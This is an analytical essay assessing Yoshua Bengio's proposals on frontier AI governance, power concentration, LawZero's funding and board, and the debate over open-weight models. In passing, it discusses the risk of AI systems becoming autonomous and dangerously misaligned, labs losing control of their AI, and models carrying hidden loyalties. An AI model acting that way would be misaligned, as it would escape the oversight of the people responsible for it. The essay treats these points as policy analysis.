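SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI safety, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 30,000 chips could perform that many in about three months. So Bengio's figure of tens of thousands of chips still looks about right, but plenty of large companies and rich states could afford them.

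Bengio argued in 2024 that exponentially rising training costs would keep the field small. The computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. But the paper estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. Matching last year's best model therefore gets cheaper for anyone who knows the new methods, even as surpassing it gets more expensive. That knowledge can leak or leave with an employee, so it may be a less durable barrier to competitors than a data centre.

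No company has a clear lead. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude were fairly interchangeable.

Open-weight models, some of the strongest of which are Chinese, trail the best closed models. The gap may be wider than it appears in public comparisons, because companies already use some models they have not released. Open-weight models still make a lasting monopoly harder to maintain, whether or not it is wise to publish them.

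The argument about a runaway lead concerns what happens once AI can do the work of AI researchers. Cotra, like Bengio, thinks a lead of a few months could become decisive at that point. Close competition today doesn't refute this, because the companies could remain close until shortly before one of them got far ahead. If the gaps between them began to widen as AI took over more of their research, that would be better evidence of whether the argument is right.

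### Market power and the power to dominate

A market led by three companies is concentrated, and that may be enough to cause some of what Bengio warns about, such as monopoly profits, bought influence and countries that depend on foreign suppliers. But it is still far from a situation in which one company has so much power that courts, voters and rival states can no longer counter it.

*Extreme power concentration* gives a sense of how far away such concentration is. No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or 0.6% of the $110 trillion world economy. Even a company that size depends on its suppliers to deliver and its customers to keep paying.

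The profile also considers whether a company or country could dominate by growing richer than the rest of the world combined. It would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up some of the gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and not worry that one of its own factions might later do the same to it. A company could conceivably get that rich by replacing workers, since human labour earns roughly $50 trillion a year. But it would need a near-monopoly, because with three rival suppliers, competition would push prices down and leave much of the gain with their customers.

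These figures are weak evidence about whether governments could use AI to concentrate power. A head of government who already commands an army needs only one company willing to supply AI, not a monopoly on it, and a market with three closely matched companies has three potential suppliers.

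## Would his remedies spread power or concentrate it?

Bengio's proposals would let fewer people hold the most capable AI systems, and he has acknowledged that this concentrates the technology. The proposals would also give more people a say in how those systems are used. He relies on this wider supervision to stop the holders from dominating everyone else.

### Fewer holders and more overseers

Bengio set out the restrictions most fully in his Senate statement. Developers would have to register any system trained with a very large amount of computing power, which regulators can measure before they know what the system can do. If a system could be catastrophically dangerous, its developer would need permission to build it and would first have to show that it would be safe, much as drug companies do with new medicines. Bengio also wanted the regulator to have a one-way off-switch. A regulator,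 rather than a company's chief executive, would decide whether anyone could publish a powerful model's parameters.

In the 2023 FAQ, Bengio wrote that only superhuman systems that are "not demonstrably safe" need restricting. A year later, he thought that publishing the models available then might well do more good than harm, because it let academics study their safety.

To supervise AI companies, governments could require them to include independent scientists and representatives of civil society and the international community on their boards. Trusted researchers could inspect a system's code under technical controls that stop them from taking it away. Bengio also wanted the profits from AI redistributed for everyone's benefit.

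Treaties would extend this supervision across borders. Poorer countries would have little reason to sign a treaty that only restricted them, so Bengio argues that any treaty must forbid using AI for domination, including economic domination, and share the benefits globally. Governments would also need a way to check compliance, which is hard because software is easy to hide. He suggests advanced chips that run only code approved by an authority the signatories choose together.

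In the Aspen paper, Bengio also considered putting most frontier work under "a secured governmental umbrella", with private partners and safe commercial spin-offs. He thought this would help with all the dangers he had listed, including threats to the rule of law. That is doubtful, because Torges's estimates attribute most of the takeover risk to heads of government, and this arrangement would bring the best AI closer to them. In the same paper, Bengio calls for new checks and balances against a self-coup, but he expects them to take years.

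### Why several laboratories?

Bengio's most direct remedy for concentrated power is a network of laboratories. In June 2023, he thought the most powerful systems should ideally stay with neutral international organisations resembling a combination of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. By September, he wanted several independent non-profit laboratories in different democracies, funded mostly by governments and devoted to defending humanity against rogue AIs. Their rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. They would share discoveries with one another but keep dangerous ones secret from everyone else.

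The network is meant to avoid a single point of failure, meaning one laboratory, company or state whose failure or abuse no comparable power could counter. If an authoritarian government seized a laboratory that was far ahead of the others, or that laboratory lost control of its AI, nobody could resist. Sharing progress would give the other laboratories systems about as capable, so they could fight back. Bengio wants the laboratories to be non-profits partly because a company would want to keep an important discovery to itself.

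The network makes failures more common in the hope of making each one survivable. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 10% chance of failing badly over some period. With only one laboratory, there is a 10% chance of a failure that nobody can counter. With five that fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is only 0.001%, but the chance that at least one does rises to 41%.

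That works only if the surviving laboratories can defend everyone in time and the failures are independent. Sharing makes independence less likely, because a flaw in a shared method would affect all five. The laboratories would also answer to an umbrella organisation that sets their rules and might pool their computing resources. Bengio wants multilateral checks on it, but whoever captured it could influence every laboratory. The secrecy that keeps discoveries from criminals would also make it harder for voters to know what the laboratories were doing.

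### Does LawZero follow the design?

LawZero resembles one of these laboratories, though it began with private money. Its backers included the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2026). LawZero moved closer to public funding in February 2026, when Canada and Germany named its work as a possible area for cooperation in a joint declaration (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). That month the Canadian government also signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which hoped to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*).

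According to LawZero (2026), the Canadian and German governments announced up to C$300 million in funding for it on 16 September. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) leaves out the "up to". The money will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

Funding from two democracies fits the 2023 design, in which governments negotiate funding together so that none of them can use a laboratory for its own ends. But the Montreal and Berlin offices belong to the same organisation, so they don't give the protection that two independent laboratories would. LawZero also lacks the money to match a frontier company. Even the full C$300 million is well below the estimated cost of training Grok 4 alone. If a leading company lost control of its best system, LawZero would probably have no comparable system to counter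 it.

LawZero (2026) announced a six-member board in January, chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. The other members are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Sir John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce; Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila; and Bengio himself. Two former prime ministers, Stefan Löfven of Sweden and Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand, sit on an unpaid advisory council, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026).

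The board is more varied than most company boards, and it includes people from civil society and research, as Bengio recommended. It could be more independent of him, since its six members include Bengio himself and the head of the institute he founded. He also recommended including representatives of other countries or of the international community. The former prime ministers bring international experience, but they only advise. The January announcement mentions neither an umbrella organisation nor sister laboratories.

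Riehl reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure. In the same article, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praises the investment for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and getting AI built "on Canadian terms". Ministers normally talk about public money this way, but his praise also expresses a mild form of the national interest that Bengio wanted to keep out of these laboratories.

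### Counting the people who could order a catastrophe

Bengio's case for restricting access is easiest to see in a formula from his 2023 FAQ. Bengio offered it as a way to estimate the risk of catastrophe from rogue AIs if society changes nothing important about how it regulates AI:

Risk ≈ PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

- PA is the probability that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford.
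- PB is the probability, if that happens, that someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal whose achievement would be catastrophic.
- PC is the probability, again if A happens, that someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- PD is the probability that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe even if A happens and then B or C does.

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. If PA is 50%, PB 20%, PC 30% and PD 60%, the middle part is 44% and the overall risk is about 9%. Bengio gave no values and asked readers to choose their own.

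He added in passing that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. A simple illustration for PB shows why. Suppose each holder of a superhuman AI independently has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of ordering a catastrophe. With n holders:

PB = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten thousand holders, PB is about 1%, and with ten it is about 0.001%. The overall risk falls by the same factor only if PC falls too. If PC stayed at 10%, cutting the number of holders to ten would lower the middle part of the formula only from 10.9% to 10%. Fewer holders should mean fewer careless instructions, but the ten who remain might be the companies racing hardest.

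The illustration leaves out what those ten might do with their power. Someone who would never order a mass killing might well use AI to stay in office or ruin a competitor. If each of the ten had a 1% chance of trying to rule over everyone else, the chance that at least one would try would be nearly 10%, almost 10,000 times the PB calculated above. Each person's chance may also change. In the 2023 essay, Bengio warned that power tends to corrupt, "the more so when that power is vast".

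The FAQ counts severe damage to democracy as a catastrophe, so PB could include such attempts. But PD would then also depend on the number of holders. With 10,000 holders, many more would probably try to dominate than with ten, but each would face 9,999 others with a comparable AI, rather than nine rivals to defeat or recruit. Restricting access therefore helps most against harms that one person can cause alone, such as releasing a pathogen, but it can worsen harms that depend on everyone else being weak.

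### The case for open models

Yann LeCun and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, see concentration as AI's greatest risk and openness as the answer to it. The case for their position, which doesn't depend on most users being good or careful, is that any system of permission lets a small group decide who may use the most powerful technology. The public has to trust that group and all its successors, but nobody has to trust them once a model is public. A government can't take a public model back from its opponents. A foreign supplier can't switch it off in a country that runs its own copy, which would ease the dependence Bengio warned about in Copenhagen. Outsiders can also examine the model for hidden loyalties, which they can't easily do when they can reach a system only through a company's website.

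This objection is hardest to answer when the authority imposing the restrictions is itself the danger, as when an elected leader is planning a self-coup. Bengio asked whether company executives or democratically chosen governments should set the limits on publishing models. He said the answer should be obvious to anyone who believes in democracy, but it is less obvious in such a case.

The first of his two main replies is that open models wouldn't disperse power very far, because training is becoming so expensive that few organisations could build the largest ones. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also doubts that open models disperse power. Running a model takes chips as well. If a company with 100,000 chips and a university with ten download the same model, the company can run 10,000 times as many copies. The best open models also trail the best closed ones. These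 are good reasons to think openness is not enough, but they don't show that restricting models would spread power any better. If only a few organisations can build the largest models, publishing them is one of the few ways anyone else can get them.

His second reply, about safety, is stronger. Attackers can find weaknesses in an open model more easily, and its developer can't repair the copies already in circulation. Bengio doubts that many good AIs would reliably defeat a few bad ones, because some weapons favour the attacker. Someone could prepare a pathogen in secret and release it before anyone had a cure.

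That reply also counts against his own network, whose remaining laboratories are supposed to protect everyone if one fails. If attackers have a large enough advantage, neither thousands of open copies nor four loyal laboratories could respond in time. The network still has better odds, since an attack could start in fewer places and its members can prepare together, but Bengio can't call defence unreliable for open models and then rely on it for his laboratories.

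### Who would write the rules?

Rules based on computing power also risk regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. The companies with the most computing power also have the engineers a regulator would need to consult. They can afford to prove that their systems are safe, but a smaller competitor may not be able to, so stricter standards of proof give large companies more protection from competition.

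A threshold may also cover smaller developers over time. Bengio says it would have to change as AI becomes more efficient. At the pace of algorithmic progress that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 10^24 within four years to keep covering equally capable models. A rule written for a few very large companies could then apply to a university or a start-up. If the regulator left the threshold unchanged, dangerous models would fall below it.

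The proposed chips would add to the risk. If advanced chips ran only approved code, whoever controlled the approvals could remotely shut out a rival or a political opponent. Bengio's condition that the parties choose the authority together is therefore essential.

Bengio anticipated much of this in the 2023 essay. He wrote that licensing and limits on open models could be "detrimental to democracy" by increasing concentration, and that those who controlled the few permitted laboratories might become dangerously powerful. He therefore made the laboratories' mission and governance part of the proposal. This design is reasonable, but it does not protect a country that adopts only the licensing.

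He has also pointed out that technology companies have lobbied hard, and often successfully, against regulation. This is some evidence that they don't expect strict rules to help them, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture, since a company can fight a law and still shape the version that passes.

### Does talk of catastrophe help the companies?

Some critics think warnings about superhuman AI are hype that benefits the companies building it. A product that might end the world sounds impressive and seems to need a few trusted experts to manage it. The heads of AI laboratories gave this suspicion some support by signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk along with Bengio. In the FAQ, Bengio answered that more than 100 professors had also signed it, and that the missing pieces of superhuman AI might well arrive within a decade. Those are reasons to think the warning is sincere and possibly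 correct, but a correct warning can still help large companies. Bengio conceded that policies must not "magnify an already unfair concentration of power".

A related complaint is that talk of distant catastrophes draws attention away from the harm AI does now and the power its makers already hold. Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risk for this reason. He compares this to asking someone not to discuss climate change because it might distract from child labour. He also argues that people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophic risk need many of the same measures, such as audits, oversight and enforceable regulation, and that infighting between them helps companies that oppose those measures. In 2023 he thought that media attention to existential risk was also speeding up political action on present harms.

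He is right that the two concerns are compatible in principle. But his own proposals partly support the critics. Antitrust enforcement, which he asked for in 2017, appears in neither the Senate statement nor the Aspen paper. Registration, safety tests and mixed boards would restrain the largest companies' behavior but do little to reduce their size.

### Can public institutions hold it more safely?

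Most of these disputes depend on whether AI is safer when it is restricted to accountable public institutions or when it is widely released. Bengio thinks restriction is safer if several democracies share control. Supporters of open models think that institutions fail, and that the public will be safer if it already has the technology when they do.

His proposal has little precedent. His main models are CERN and the IAEA, which Bengio calls non-governmental in the Aspen paper, although their member governments control them. CERN mostly studies particles that have no military use, and the IAEA inspects nuclear material without holding an arsenal. Neither has had to keep a tool that could make its owner dominant, or refuse to hand one over to a member government that demanded it.

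Wide release also can't be undone, whereas a government that restricts a model can publish it later if the danger turns out to be small. This favours restriction while people are still unsure how dangerous the models are, as long as the institution controlling them is willing to give up that control later, which a captured institution would not be.

The order in which the remedies take effect may matter as much as their design. One legislature can pass a licensing law, while the network needs several governments to agree, build laboratories and keep paying for them. Bengio warned in the Aspen paper that addressing one danger and neglecting the others could be "a monumental mistake", and imposing restrictions years before independent oversight exists could be such a mistake. A legislature could reduce the risk by making a licensing law expire unless that oversight was in place by a set date,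 but neither the Senate statement nor the Aspen paper proposes this.
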